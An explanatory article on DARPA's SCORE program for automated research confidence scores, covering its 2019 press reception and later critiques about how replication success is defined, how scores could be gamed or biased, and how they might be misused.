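# Reception and criticism of DARPA SCORE's automated research credibility scores

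## What did DARPA propose, and how did the press present it in 2019?

Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence, or SCORE, was a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon body that pays for high-risk research. It began in 2019, and its main results appeared in April 2026. DARPA wanted software that could give published claims from psychology, economics, sociology and neighbouring fields a confidence score, a number showing how likely a claim is to hold up when somebody checks it. Journalists compared this to a credit score and to a bullshit detector. Scholars have argued over whether one number can convey how credible a claim is, whether researchers would learn to game it, and who might misuse it.

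DARPA explained on its program page, *SCORE*, that defense staff use social science to design plans, guide investments and model how people behave, on subjects such as deterrence and extremism. But much of that science had done badly when other researchers repeated it. In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) put the success rates of the large replication projects in these fields at between 39% and 62%. DARPA worried that planners who could not tell the good studies from the bad might rely on a weak finding or give up on the literature altogether.

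### From a request for ideas to a program

DARPA first made the idea public in June 2017 in a request for information, *Confidence Levels for the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2017). The agency asked for automated or partly automated ways to tell a non-expert how much confidence to place in a piece of research. One of its examples was the claim that hurricanes' names influence how people behave.

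DARPA expressed more doubt in its request than the request's later reputation suggests. It asked whether a score should attach to a single claim, a whole study, an author or an entire discipline. It also asked how to stop people gaming a "sum" score, in which high marks in several categories could hide a critical failure in another, and how to address the complaint that such ratings blur several things into a single number. DARPA pointed out that the right level of confidence depends on how a claim is used. A claim about individualist and collectivist cultures might be good enough for background reading but too shaky to build into a simulation that informs policy. Much of the later criticism starts from one of these questions.

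In one reply, *An architecture for automated estimation of the reliability, reproducibility, and robustness*, written at the University of California, Berkeley, Suchow (2017) warned that the problem was unlikely to have a compact solution, because hundreds of things can go wrong in a study, from software bugs to mistranslated surveys. Suchow proposed a large library of small detectors, each looking for one kind of flaw, the way a grammar checker looks for one kind of mistake. The system would combine their findings with experts' opinions of how plausible the claim was to begin with. Users could then summarize the results in whatever way suited their purpose.

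A year later, DARPA published its formal call for proposals, *Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence* (2018). It asked for tools that were at least as reliable as the best human methods and could explain their scores. It ruled out "blackbox" algorithms whose results a defense user could not follow. DARPA also planned to test whether people could game the software. In an endnote that news reports rarely mentioned, it warned that a low replicability score may mean only that the research is exploratory, and does not necessarily mean that the claim is false.

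Explaining what the score measured requires some terms that people outside the field often treat as synonyms. Suppose a paper reports that people who received a text-message reminder before an election were more likely to vote. The first three definitions here follow the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

- Reproducibility: the same analysis of the same data gives the reported result. A second analyst reruns the paper's calculation on the paper's own voter file and gets the same figure.
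- Robustness: other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result. The gap survives when an analyst adjusts for age in a different way.
- Replicability: testing the same question on new data gives a similar result. The gap turns up again among different voters at a later election.
- Credibility: how far a reader should trust the finding, all things considered. If only people who had signed up for reminders received them, and such people vote more anyway, the result could pass all three checks without the reminders having done anything.

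DARPA's 2018 definition of a confidence score covered reproducibility and replicability, and the agency asked bidders to suggest how to weight the two in a combined figure. Even a perfect score, as DARPA defined it, would therefore have predicted only whether results could be repeated, and would not have addressed the problem with the text messages.

### Who did the work

DARPA divided the program into three parts and barred any person or organisation from working on more than one. A data group would collect claims and repeat some of the studies. Expert groups would predict which claims would hold up, aiming for at least 80% accuracy when checked against the repeated studies. Algorithm groups would then build software that, by the end of the program, could score a claim in under half an hour.

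DARPA planned to judge the algorithms by how closely their scores overlapped with those of the best human method, with the required overlap rising from 75% to 95% over the second phase. Under that rule, software that copied the experts' mistakes would have done well. The replications were meant to show whether the human forecasts used as the standard were accurate.

The data work went to the Center for Open Science, a Virginia nonprofit that had already run several large replication projects. In *Can machines determine the credibility of research claims?* (2019), the Center announced its role under a three-year agreement potentially worth more than $7.6 million. Partners at the University of Pennsylvania and Syracuse University would help build the database. The Center's call for collaborators, *The SCORE Project* (2019), described a database of about 30,000 papers, with about 3,000 of them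 coded in detail and up to 300 replicated or reanalysed. By May 2022, the Center had manually extracted 7,066 claims, according to *Next Steps for the SCORE Project* (Errington and Tyner, 2022).

Two teams collected human forecasts. One of them, the repliCATS project led by Fiona Fidler at the University of Melbourne, received up to US$6.5 million, according to the university's *Major new grant to investigate credibility of social research claims*. Its experts investigated and discussed each claim in small groups, then gave their estimates without having to reach a consensus. The organisers then combined the estimates.

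The other team, Replication Markets, had people bet on whether claims would replicate. A contract might pay $1 if a claim replicated, so a price of 60 cents meant a forecast of a 60% chance. There was already some evidence that the method worked, as Liu and colleagues reported that earlier markets had correctly predicted 73% of 104 replications. In the first SCORE round, 218 active traders made 1,729 trades after a week of individual surveys. But the program expected to run only about 250 replications for some 3,000 papers, so most bets would never settle. Traders who guessed which studies the program would test could concentrate on those and neglect the rest. The team's response included a scoring rule that rewards forecasters without waiting for the true outcome.

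Three more teams built the machine systems. Synthetic Markets, led from Pennsylvania State University, filled a prediction market with trading bots. MACROSCORE came from the University of Southern California. Its *Scoring Scientific Research* described a knowledge graph, a linked map of scientific claims, that would draw on the text of papers, co-authorship and citation networks, and social media. The company Two Six Technologies built A+. The Center for Open Science reported in 2026 that none of the three systems consistently predicted which claims would replicate.

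### Bots, bullshit and credit scores

The press focused on automation before the program existed. In June 2017, Nextgov's *How Bots Can Help DARPA's Confidence Problem* presented DARPA's request for information as a search for bots that would keep Pentagon staff from being misled by faulty studies. The article described the purpose accurately and mentioned that the system might be only partly automated and that an early-stage study might get a low score simply for being exploratory. It left out DARPA's questions about gaming and about blurring several things into one number, and it quoted no critics.

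In *Wired*, Adam Rogers described the same request as a plan for a "BS detector". The phrase stuck, although it suits the proposal badly. DARPA wanted a graded forecast that could come out low for honest early work, whereas a bullshit detector catches people who are wrong or pretending. On the blog The Last Word on Nothing, the science writer Ann Finkbeiner noted the difference in tone between her own description, solutions to credibility problems, and Rogers's, bullshit detection.

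The plainest early objection came from a blogger. Freethought Blogs' *Building a Science Detector*, posted in August 2017, made four complaints about the request:

1. Science already has confidence intervals and meta-analyses, and researchers neglect them.
2. A score for published papers misses all the studies that nobody published.
3. The replication crisis reaches well beyond social science, into biomedicine and chemistry.
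4. Confidence isn't everything.

As an example of the last of these, the blogger recalled the Princeton experiments in which people tried to influence random number generators with their minds. Over millions of trials, the results were extremely statistically significant, with a success rate of about 50.1% compared with the 50% expected by chance. That could be evidence of psychic powers or of a small bias in the procedure. The blogger wrote that expressing such complexities in a number that a lay person can understand is "extremely difficult, perhaps impossible."

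Some of these complaints are stronger than others. The first is partly beside the point, since a confidence interval is calculated as if the study's data and analysis were sound, and cannot show that the researchers tried ten analyses and reported one. DARPA knew about the second problem, having listed unpublished results among the signals a system might use, but recognizing the problem does not correct for it. The fourth complaint still holds, because an effect can be tiny, statistically solid and even repeatable while its explanation remains unsettled, and a forecast of replication does not help explain it.

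Reporters who led with algorithms were following the participants' press releases, which put artificial intelligence in the headline or the first line when the program started in February 2019. The Center for Open Science asked whether machines could determine credibility. The University of Melbourne first described a program to develop AI, then explained that its own team would recruit thousands of human experts.

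*Wired* returned to the subject that month. Social Science Space's *DARPA Aims to Score Social and Behavioral Research* (2019) gave the headline as "Darpa Wants to Solve Science's Reproducibility Crisis With AI"; the magazine also used a version with "Robots". Both versions promised much more than DARPA had. The agency wanted to help its staff cope with an unreliable literature, which would not make the literature more reliable. The headline also left out the people doing the forecasting and the replications. Rogers asked an outsider for comment, the sociologist Duncan Watts of Microsoft, who called the task "super-hard" but approved of DARPA's decision to try it anyway, which he thought typical of the agency.

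The fuller reports described the program's structure mostly correctly. Times Higher Education's *Bid to use AI to predict research reproducibility launched* (2019) described the database, the academics who would score about 3,000 claims, and the replications that would test both the academics and the algorithms. It also included the clearest caution of the year. Brian Nosek, the Center's director, said there was "a long way to go" before anyone could call the algorithms precise, reliable, generalisable and valid. He expected them to end up as a cheap and quick first look at a paper. His colleague Tim Errington hoped that confidence scores might become a reliable metric for the scientific community if the algorithms worked. That would be a much broader use than advising defense analysts, and researchers would see the scores given to their own work.

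Social Science Space also described the human and machine steps in order, and mentioned that DARPA wanted non-specialists to be able to understand how a score was produced. It named only the Center and the two American universities as partners. *An algorithm for evaluating research credibility* (2019), in the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, was less accurate. It said the system would assess whether findings "are actually true", a reading DARPA's endnote had warned against. It also said researchers would redo the experiments in all 3,000 papers, though the Center had planned to do so for only a tenth of them. But it discussed the risk of failure more directly than most coverage, noting that an earlier replication project by the Center had stopped before reaching half of its planned 50 studies.

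Several of these reports, including those in *Times Higher Education* and *Pesquisa FAPESP*, mistakenly gave $7.6 million as the cost of an AI project. That was the Center's share, which paid for the database and the replications, while other teams recruited the experts and wrote the algorithms. The Center's award and the Melbourne grant were the two best publicised. Together they were worth up to about $14 million, and they went to teams whose main work was gathering evidence and human judgment.

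Zimmer (2026), looking back in the *New York Times*, credited Adam Russell, the anthropologist who managed the program for DARPA, with imagining a kind of credit score for science that would separate findings fit to base a policy on from findings fit for an airport book. The phrase also appears in Valdosta State University's *DARPA Officer Talks Social and Behavioral Science Reliability Initiative*, a summary of Russell's interview with *Nature Index*. The comparison is better than "bullshit detector" because a credit score is understood as a forecast based on many signals rather than a verdict. It is also uncomfortable, because a credit score rates a borrower. SCORE was supposed to rate single claims, yet the signals in the summary include the reputation of the author and the institution alongside sample size and shared data.

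Russell made modest claims for the program in that interview. He said that irreproducibility would always be a feature of research, and according to the summary, DARPA would use the tools alongside human experts. "The plan is not to replace humans with machines", he told *Nature*, and Pesquisa FAPESP repeated the remark.

There were few named critics in 2019. The cautions in that year's coverage came mostly from Nosek and Russell, who were running the program, while Watts, the outsider, hoped it would succeed. The sharper objections dated from 2017, when DARPA itself had raised several of them.

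## Can one number say how credible a finding is?

In 2017 DARPA asked how to address the complaint that a rating blurs several things into a single number. Carole Lee, a philosopher at the University of Washington, developed that complaint into a detailed argument in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (January 2026). The paper is about automated tools for judging research in general, and its main example is a model built outside SCORE. It mentions DARPA only briefly, as an agency whose needs encourage people to read too much into such tools.

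### How a narrow measure becomes a broad one

Lee calls the mistake "inference by false ascent", a term she takes from the philosophers Julian Reiss and Nancy Cartwright. Somebody designs a measure for one job, and other people then redescribe it in more abstract terms. Because the abstract description covers many other jobs, they use the measure for those too, whether or not it does them well.

Her precedent is the journal impact factor, a figure based on how often other papers cite a journal's articles. It began as a way to help librarians decide which journals to buy. After people began calling it a measure of "scientific impact", they used it to judge individual articles and authors, although a journal's average is a poor guide to any one article in it.

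Lee then applies this to a machine-learning model from Northwestern University, described in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence* (Yang, Wu and Uzzi, 2020). The researchers trained it on 96 psychology studies that others had already repeated, and tested it on 317 more from psychology and economics. One version used only a paper's prose, another only its reported statistics, and a third used both. The forecasts were right for 65% to 78% of the test studies. For comparison, about 39% of the training studies had replicated, so always forecasting failure would have been right for about 61% of those.

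To train such a model, researchers have to label each study a success or a failure. Yang and colleagues used the replication team's overall verdict. Lee found in the data that the teams had overwhelmingly judged a replication successful when the new result was statistically significant in the same direction as the old one. (By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05, where p is the chance of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.) So the model had, in effect, learned to forecast whether a replication would produce such a result. But Yang and colleagues wrote that it "predicts replicability", and later that it could improve "confidence in findings". Lee thinks the second phrase goes furthest beyond what the model forecasts, because confidence in a claim should rest on all the evidence for it, including the original study.

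She also says Yang and colleagues used the replication team's verdict as their label because replication reports commonly included it. This let them assemble 413 studies, which is still a small number for machine learning.

Lee's reading is slightly unfair to the model's builders. They proposed in their abstract using the model alongside prediction markets and surveys, to choose studies for expensive replications, and to give researchers feedback before they submit a paper. None of those uses requires the score to measure trustworthiness. Their university was less careful in Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* (2023), which presented a successor tool as "building confidence in the findings among scientists, funding agencies, and the public".

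Lee writes that worries about fake and unreliable papers create a demand for this kind of repurposing. Her national security example is DARPA's call for confidence scores, and she treats the "BS detector" label as a sign of the same demand.

She could have gone further, because the program's own vocabulary made it easy to mistake a replication forecast for a measure of credibility. In *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (2020), SCORE's forecasters defined a confidence score only as a forecast of independent replication. But Alipourfard, Arendt, Benjamin and colleagues (2021), in *Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE)*, introduced the same scores as an answer to the need for "credibility indicators". Someone who saw only the score could not tell from its name that it was a forecast about repeating a study.

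### What counts as a successful replication?

Lee's objection matters more because not everyone agrees on what replicability is. The training studies for the 2020 model came from a project in which psychologists repeated 100 published studies. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, reported that 36% of the replications were statistically significant, and that 47% of the original effects fell inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the new data. When the team pooled the old and new data, 68% of the effects were significant in the original direction.

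A replication can fail one test and pass another. Suppose a study of 100 people finds a correlation of r = 0.25 between two traits, with p about 0.01. A second team tests 60 people and finds r = 0.20, with p about 0.13. The replication fails the significance test, even though the two correlations are nearly the same.

To pool the studies, a statistician converts each correlation to a scale on which its standard error depends only on sample size, giving 0.255 and 0.203. Each value is then weighted by its study's sample size minus three, so the average is (97 × 0.255 + 57 × 0.203) / 154, or about 0.236. Dividing that by its standard error, 1/√154 or about 0.081, gives 2.93, which corresponds to p of about 0.003, so the evidence for the claim is stronger with the "failed" replication than without it.

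Lee draws on epidemiologists who prefer this total-evidence approach for judging how far to trust a claim, especially one that will guide policy. They point out that the opposite can happen too. Several studies of the breast cancer drug tamoxifen could each find no significant effect on survival, and so appear to confirm one another, while a pooled analysis found an effect.

But pooling also has a serious weakness. If the second team in the invented example had found no correlation at all, the original study's result would still make the pooled result significant.

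| Test of success | Second study finds r = 0.20 | Second study finds r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant in the same direction | Fails (p ≈ 0.13) | Fails |
| Original r inside the new 95% confidence interval | Passes (−0.06 to 0.43) | Just passes (−0.254 to 0.254) |
| Significant when pooled | Passes (p ≈ 0.003) | Passes (p ≈ 0.046) |

The same thing can happen with real studies. In *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure*, Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2024) took 17 original studies from SCORE and calculated how large an effect a replication with twice as many participants would need to find for the pooled result to be significant. For 13 of the 17, an effect of zero would have been enough. With five times as many participants as the original, this was still true for seven.

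But journals prefer significant results, so published studies tend to exaggerate effects. Lee imagines replicators who refuse to pool for this reason, and accepts that they and the epidemiologists could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the right measure. Her general point holds, but simple pooling is a poor guide to confidence when the original study was published because its result was significant.

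Lee proposes judging a measure by the job it has to do. She borrows an example from Reiss, who compares two ways of measuring inflation. One tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods, while the other allows for shoppers switching to cheaper goods. Neither is the true index, but the second is more suitable for updating Social Security benefits. Lee relies on open criticism among researchers to address disputes about which job matters and which measure suits it. These researchers must have different outlooks, share some standards and respond to one another. She admits this can't guarantee agreement.

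SCORE's replication team had the same problem on a larger scale. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 tests of success and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, partly because some tests suited only some of the papers. Pooling the original and replication data gave the highest rate, but the team cautioned that this is not an independent test of the original. At the low end, tests that compare effect sizes can count a replication as a failure because its effect was larger than the original. The replicators' own verdicts had a correlation of 0.98 with statistical significance. Lee had found much the same in the 2015 data.

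Daniel Lakens, who writes on statistics and the philosophy of science, criticized this variety in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (2026), arguing that only one way is coherent. A replication should test whether researchers can make the original claim again by applying the same rule to new data. If the original study relied on a significance test, the replication should too, and if the size of the effect was part of the claim, the replication should also compare sizes. The other eleven tests are legitimate statistics for other questions.

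This is a good defense of SCORE's two main measures, and it shows that a definition can have better grounds than convenience, but it only partly answers Lee. Lakens derives the rule from one philosophy of science, in which researchers make tentative claims using tests with known error rates. Knowing that a claim survived such a test doesn't settle how much a policymaker should trust it.

### One replication is often too little

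Even after choosing a definition, researchers may not have enough data to apply it. Van Aert and van Assen, who had also worked on SCORE's replication paper, examined this problem with López-Nicolás in *Evaluation of replication success* (September 2026), using SCORE's sample sizes. They assumed various true effects, kept only original studies that would have come out significant, as nearly all of SCORE's had, and calculated how often each test would reach the right answer. They concluded that one original study and one replication are often not enough to determine whether the replication succeeded. In SCORE, 259 of the 274 replicated claims had only one replication.

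SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6%, but power here means the chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported, and the originals reported effects that were too large. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. By the standard formula, a replication with 556 people, the median size in the reanalysis, would detect a true correlation of 0.1 only about 65% of the time. The rest of the time, a real but small effect would be counted as a failed replication. Van Aert and colleagues found that the significance test needed a replication of roughly 2,200 people to perform well on effects that small.

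Simple pooling had the opposite problem: when replications had 215 people, it found an effect in up to 73% of cases where there was none. The three statisticians preferred methods that pool the data but correct for the selection of original studies with significant results. The method they favoured most found evidence of an effect in 72.9% of 225 pairs of studies, while the replications alone were significant in 58.7%. Another method sorted effects into zero, small, medium and large. For 22.7% of the pairs it analysed, and 36.6% of those in psychology, no category reached a probability of 75%. The statisticians recommended running several replications of a finding and estimating the size of the effect rather than declaring success or failure.

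The definition of success affects a scoring system twice, because its builders need labels both to train it and to test it. A model trained on verdicts based on significance learns to forecast significance. If the 36% and 68% in the 2015 project cover the same studies, the two definitions give different labels to at least 32% of them. A model that forecast the first definition perfectly would then be right at most 68% of the time under the second. Readers also can't interpret a score of 0.6 without knowing which definition of success it refers to.

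Replications can also miss real effects by chance. When that happens, the model learns from a label that wrongly marks the claim as bad, and a forecaster who judged the claim correctly gets a lower score. Replications mostly miss small effects, so a model trained on these labels could score small effects too low in general. Muradchanian and colleagues reported that SCORE defined success as a significant replication in the same direction, so this problem applies to the program as well as to the Northwestern model.

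### The participants' answer

Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science told Brown (2026), in *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed*, that replicability is "only one part" of how trustworthy a finding is, and that reducing credibility to replicability had been a practical place to start. The repliCATS team, on the experts' side of the program, had taken a similar position in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (2023). They wrote that the strongest claims meet several criteria, including reproducibility and generalising beyond one dataset, but explained that their own work focused on replicability.

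Tyner and colleagues, the replication team, made the point more forcefully. They warned that an original study and its replication can share a design flaw, as in the text-message example. They thought the problem to solve was overconfidence in published claims, more than failed replications themselves.

Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared the results of SCORE's checks on its sample of claims. The three correlations among replicability, reproducibility and robustness were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Even at the highest correlation, one measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in another. The correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably inaccurate, because the program chose claims for robustness tests partly by whether they had reproduced. The three measures' correlations with other possible signs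 of credibility were weaker still, with a median of 0.08, ignoring sign.

Disciplines also ranked differently on replication and reproducibility. Education had the highest estimated replication rate, at 63%, but the lowest reproducibility rate, at 25%. Economics had the lowest replication rate, at 43%, but its reproducibility rate of 70% was close to the highest. Several of these estimates had wide uncertainty ranges, such as 32% to 86% for replication in education.

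Abatayo and colleagues concluded that credibility has several dimensions. That is plausible, but poor measurement can also produce weak correlations, and the reanalysis by van Aert and colleagues suggests that a single replication is a noisy measure. If half the variation in each of two measures were noise, a true correlation of 0.6 between the underlying qualities would show up as 0.3. Noise alone would not explain the negative correlations, though chance might. Under either explanation, someone deciding whether to trust a paper learns little from its passing one of these checks about whether it would pass another.

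Eight of SCORE's leaders, including Fiona Fidler of repliCATS and Sarah Rajtmajer, who led one of the machine teams, responded with a commentary, *Reimagining and diversifying assessment of the credibility of research findings* (Nosek and colleagues, 2026). In its summary of the program's results, the Center for Open Science said that there was no single indicator of research credibility and called for a wider range of indicators. Ilka Gleibs, a behavioural scientist who worked on the replications, told Hochstrasser for *Reproducibility isn't everything* (2026) that credibility also involves theory, changes in context, control of bias and valid methods.

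Hochstrasser's article also shows how easily these measures are confused. It opens with the claim that only half of social-science studies "demonstrate reproducibility", but about half is the share that *replicated*. By the Center's count, 74% of the papers tested for reproducibility had passed, at least approximately. A busy analyst looking at a single score is unlikely to distinguish the two measures better than a journalist writing about why they differ.

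The participants have conceded almost all of the main point. They agree that a replication forecast is not a measure of credibility, and their own data make it hard to defend as a proxy for credibility. They have not abandoned using such forecasts to decide which claims deserve a closer look, and Lee's argument does not require them to, since she objects only when a measure is unreliable for its new purpose. Having several indicators would help only if users saw them separately, because averaging them would bring back the "sum" score that worried DARPA in 2017.

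The names do not yet reflect the concession. The Center for Open Science's *SCORE Resources* lists a follow-on project that pilots machine assessments of replicability but is called Scaling Machine Assessments of Research Trustworthiness.

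## Would scores be gamed, biased or misused?

The best-known argument about gaming and bias took place in the journal PNAS in August 2023, over a model that was not a SCORE system. Wu, Yang and Uzzi, the three researchers whose 2020 work Lee criticised, described this newer model in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (2023). They trained it on the text of 388 papers that others had already tried to replicate, then used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. Two groups of critics wrote to the journal.

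AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* points out that the three researchers had said in 2020 their method could support SCORE. But SCORE's machine teams used other methods and inputs, so a flaw in the 2023 model is not necessarily a flaw in their methods.

### Raising a score without improving the research

The 2023 model judged a paper by its wording, after its builders had removed details such as p-values and sample sizes. An author whose manuscript scores 0.4 could repeat the experiment with three times as many people, or could rephrase the abstract and see whether the score goes up. Rephrasing takes much less work, but it doesn't affect whether the result would replicate.

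Crockett, Bai, Kapoor and colleagues criticised the model in one of the two letters, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023). Two of the letter's five authors, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, explained the objections on their blog, AI Snake Oil. They based their argument about gaming on Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people have something to gain from scoring well on it. They wrote that authors can easily change the features of a text, so the model "wouldn't be useful for long". They expected the problem to be worst if funding depended on the scores.

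In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) considered how authors might respond to replicability scores. They built a model from 131 replications in psychology and economics, using statistics such as sample size and descriptive details such as a paper's length. Only eight of the 41 studies that tested an interaction effect had replicated, compared with 48 of the other 90. (An interaction effect depends on a second variable, as when a voting reminder works only on young people.) They expected some responses to improve research. Low scores might persuade researchers to stop looking for interaction effects, or to use larger samples when they did.

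Longer papers replicated less often, so authors could raise their scores by cutting pages. If 30 of 50 short papers and 20 of 50 long ones would replicate, length helps predict replication. But if authors shortened all the long papers, there would be 100 short papers, 50 of which would replicate, and length would no longer help. Altmejd and colleagues thought most such tricks would do no harm but some would make the model less accurate, and they advised anyone who adopted such a tool to plan for them.

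One precaution would be to drop every input that authors can easily change, but Altmejd and colleagues' model was somewhat less accurate when they gave it only the original effect size and p-value. Researchers can also game p-values in an older way, by trying several analyses and reporting the one that comes out significant. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), which describes a language-model tool from outside SCORE for redoing published analyses, warns that such tools could make this easier and that authors might write papers to pass the automated check.

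Wu, Yang and Uzzi answered both letters in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (2023), defending machine learning's scientific significance and its future in replication research. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are not neutral judges, complained that the reply did not engage with the substance of their points.

The three researchers' earlier descriptions of their work suggest a better answer on gaming, which is that it's hard to fake a signal you can't see. In the 2020 abstract, published in UC Santa Barbara's *Professor Brian Uzzi Publishes in PNAS* (2020), they reported that replication was correlated with word combinations that people have difficulty processing. Uzzi later suggested to Kellogg Insight that authors may reveal problems with a study in their prose without realising it. But authors could game the scores without seeing the signal if they could get a score for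 every draft, and the team was working on a website where authors could check a paper before submitting it.

Researchers might also try to game SCORE's software. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes Pennsylvania State University's bot market, which used 41 features of each paper, only seven of them statistical. The rest included the number of references and the authors' average citation record. An author could quickly add references or invite a much-cited colleague to become a co-author. Whether either change would raise the score depends on how the trained bots bid.

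Nobody appears to have shown anyone gaming the Northwestern model or SCORE's systems in practice. This is only weak reassurance, because authors have so far had nothing to gain from a high score. If defense analysts consulted the scores privately, as DARPA first intended, most authors would have little reason to game them.

### Are some researchers likely to get lower scores than they deserve?

In the other letter to PNAS, *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) tried to rebuild the 2023 model. They found 37 duplicates among the 388 training entries, and three more papers with conflicting labels. Duplicates can inflate a model's measured accuracy, because if one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model can get the answer right by recognising the paper. They probably did not matter much in this case, because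 after Mottelson and Kontogiorgos removed the 40 bad entries and adjusted the method, accuracy was 70%, slightly higher than the original 68%.

Their finding about style is more serious. They compared 220 features of the papers' language with the model's scores. At the usual significance threshold, 75 features correlated with the scores, while only about 11 would be expected to by chance. Five remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Papers that mentioned more named entities, such as people, places and organisations, tended to get lower scores (a correlation of −0.45). Cleaning up the data did not solve the problem. The corrected model's scores correlated with 40% of the language features, up from 34%.

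In 2020, Yang, Wu and Uzzi found no evidence of bias by topic, journal or discipline, or from words like "remarkable". This is compatible with Mottelson and Kontogiorgos's result, because the 2020 check covered an earlier model and a short list of possible biases, while their search was much broader. A correlation with style also doesn't prove bias. Any model that works from prose will produce scores that vary with features of the prose, and some of those features may reflect careful research. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos called the number of nouns unrelated to replicability, but their letter includes no test of whether papers with more nouns replicate more often.

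Scoring is unfair if two claims are equally likely to replicate but one scores lower because of who wrote it, where, or in what style. The 2023 model gave personality psychology an average of 55%, compared with 42% for all the papers. That gap is fair if personality studies do replicate more often. Altmejd and colleagues found ordinary reasons for such differences between fields. In their data, 44% of the social psychology experiments tested interaction effects, compared with 27% in cognitive psychology, and leaving the discipline out of the model hardly affected its accuracy. But Mottelson and Kontogiorgos pointed out that the 2023 study sorted papers into subfields mostly by journal, so a journal's house style could raise or lower the score of a whole subfield.

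Scores can also be accurate on average for a field but unfair to individual papers. Suppose 60% of claims replicate in one field and 40% in another, and a model scores every claim at its field's replication rate. The model would pass a check that compares average scores with replication rates, but it would score a large, careful study in the second field below a small, sloppy one in the first.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that results from 388 papers would carry over to 14,000 others. The training papers came mostly from prestigious journals, and somebody had thought each of them important enough to replicate. If they also came from only a few parts of the world, a model that relies on style could misjudge papers from elsewhere. Wu, Yang and Uzzi had checked that a model trained on one subfield worked on another, but Kapoor and Narayanan thought this missed many of the differences between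 the two sets of papers. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, when the two sides discussed who would suffer from the errors, Wu, Yang and Uzzi accused the critics of "weirdly" citing a Jim Crow law. The critics had cited *Race After Technology: Abolitionist Tools for the New Jim Code*, Ruha Benjamin's book on algorithmic injustice.

On this point, SCORE's inputs look worse than the Northwestern model's. *AI for assessing confidence in published findings* (Rajtmajer, 2023) lists inputs including university rank, the journal's citation figures and the authors' average h-index. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) A new researcher at a little-known university would start with low values on several of these, however good the study.

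For *Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search* (2023), a Penn State team led by Chuhao Wu showed the tool to 17 researchers. The team wrote that the tool used only author information presented in the publication, such as affiliations, and no demographic data such as age or gender. This offers some protection against bias. But papers don't print their authors' h-indexes, and *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (2023) lists author names among the inputs of a later version. Software can guess gender or nationality from a name.

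Removing the suspect inputs may not be enough. Altmejd and colleagues said they could drop the authors' gender mix and seniority with little loss of accuracy, but warned that other features could stand in for them. Something like this may have happened in the 2023 model. It used only text, yet it gave higher scores to papers whose authors had more publications and citations. University prestige made no difference. Experienced researchers may do more replicable work, or they may just write in a style that the model scores highly.

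*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes bots trained mostly on psychology and economics. Of the 402 replications in their training data, 252 were in psychology, 99 in economics and 51 in all other fields, including criminology, education and political science. The bots can abstain from betting on a paper unlike any in their training data, and in an early test they left 65% of papers without a score. Abstaining is better than guessing, but it may mean that the fields with the fewest replications also get the fewest scores.

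Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues defended the use of machines partly by noting that people's judgments are biased by the work they already know and by journals' reputations. But their system took journals' citation figures as inputs, so it could easily have picked up the same biases. By 2026 the machine teams had become more cautious. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that "opportunities for bias demand careful evaluation before real-world application".

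### What would people do with the scores?

The harm from a wrong score depends on what decision is based on it. At a cutoff of 0.5, the model by Altmejd and colleagues flagged about 75% of the studies that failed to replicate and about 30% of those that succeeded. In their data, 43% of the studies had replicated. At that rate, the model would flag about 56 of every 100 papers, including 43 that would fail to replicate and 13 that would replicate.

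If a funder uses the flags to decide which papers to replicate, those 13 mistakes waste some money, but the replications will usually expose them. A journal that rejects flagged papers turns away 13 sound ones and may never find out. Altmejd and colleagues suggested that an editor could require a replication before publishing any paper that scored below 0.7. That is milder than rejection, but it might have much the same effect on researchers who can't afford a second study.

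The builders have mostly proposed uses in which a wrong score would do less harm. The Center for Open Science said in *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 1 Results* that good forecasts would help researchers, funders and policymakers decide which important but uncertain claims to examine further. Uzzi went further in Kellogg Insight, saying that if the government wanted a new therapy to reduce suicides in the military, it could "stress-test" the study behind it before a manual replication, to help plan how to introduce the therapy. A wrong score could then delay a treatment that works. Kapoor and Narayanan also objected that the 2023 paper avoided any appeal to funding agencies, while a co-author recommended the model to them in an interview.

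There is no public record of a funder, journal or government agency using a SCORE score to make a decision. In April 2026 Nosek told Brown that new credibility indicators for the public were "probably multiple steps away".

The Center had acknowledged the risks as its part in SCORE was ending. In *Confidence at Scale* (2022), it said that the tools needed more research and testing before anyone could use them. It planned a public competition to produce more algorithms, which it hoped would improve accuracy and reduce the risk of bias. It also planned to test prototypes with researchers and study how to present scores so that people used them appropriately.

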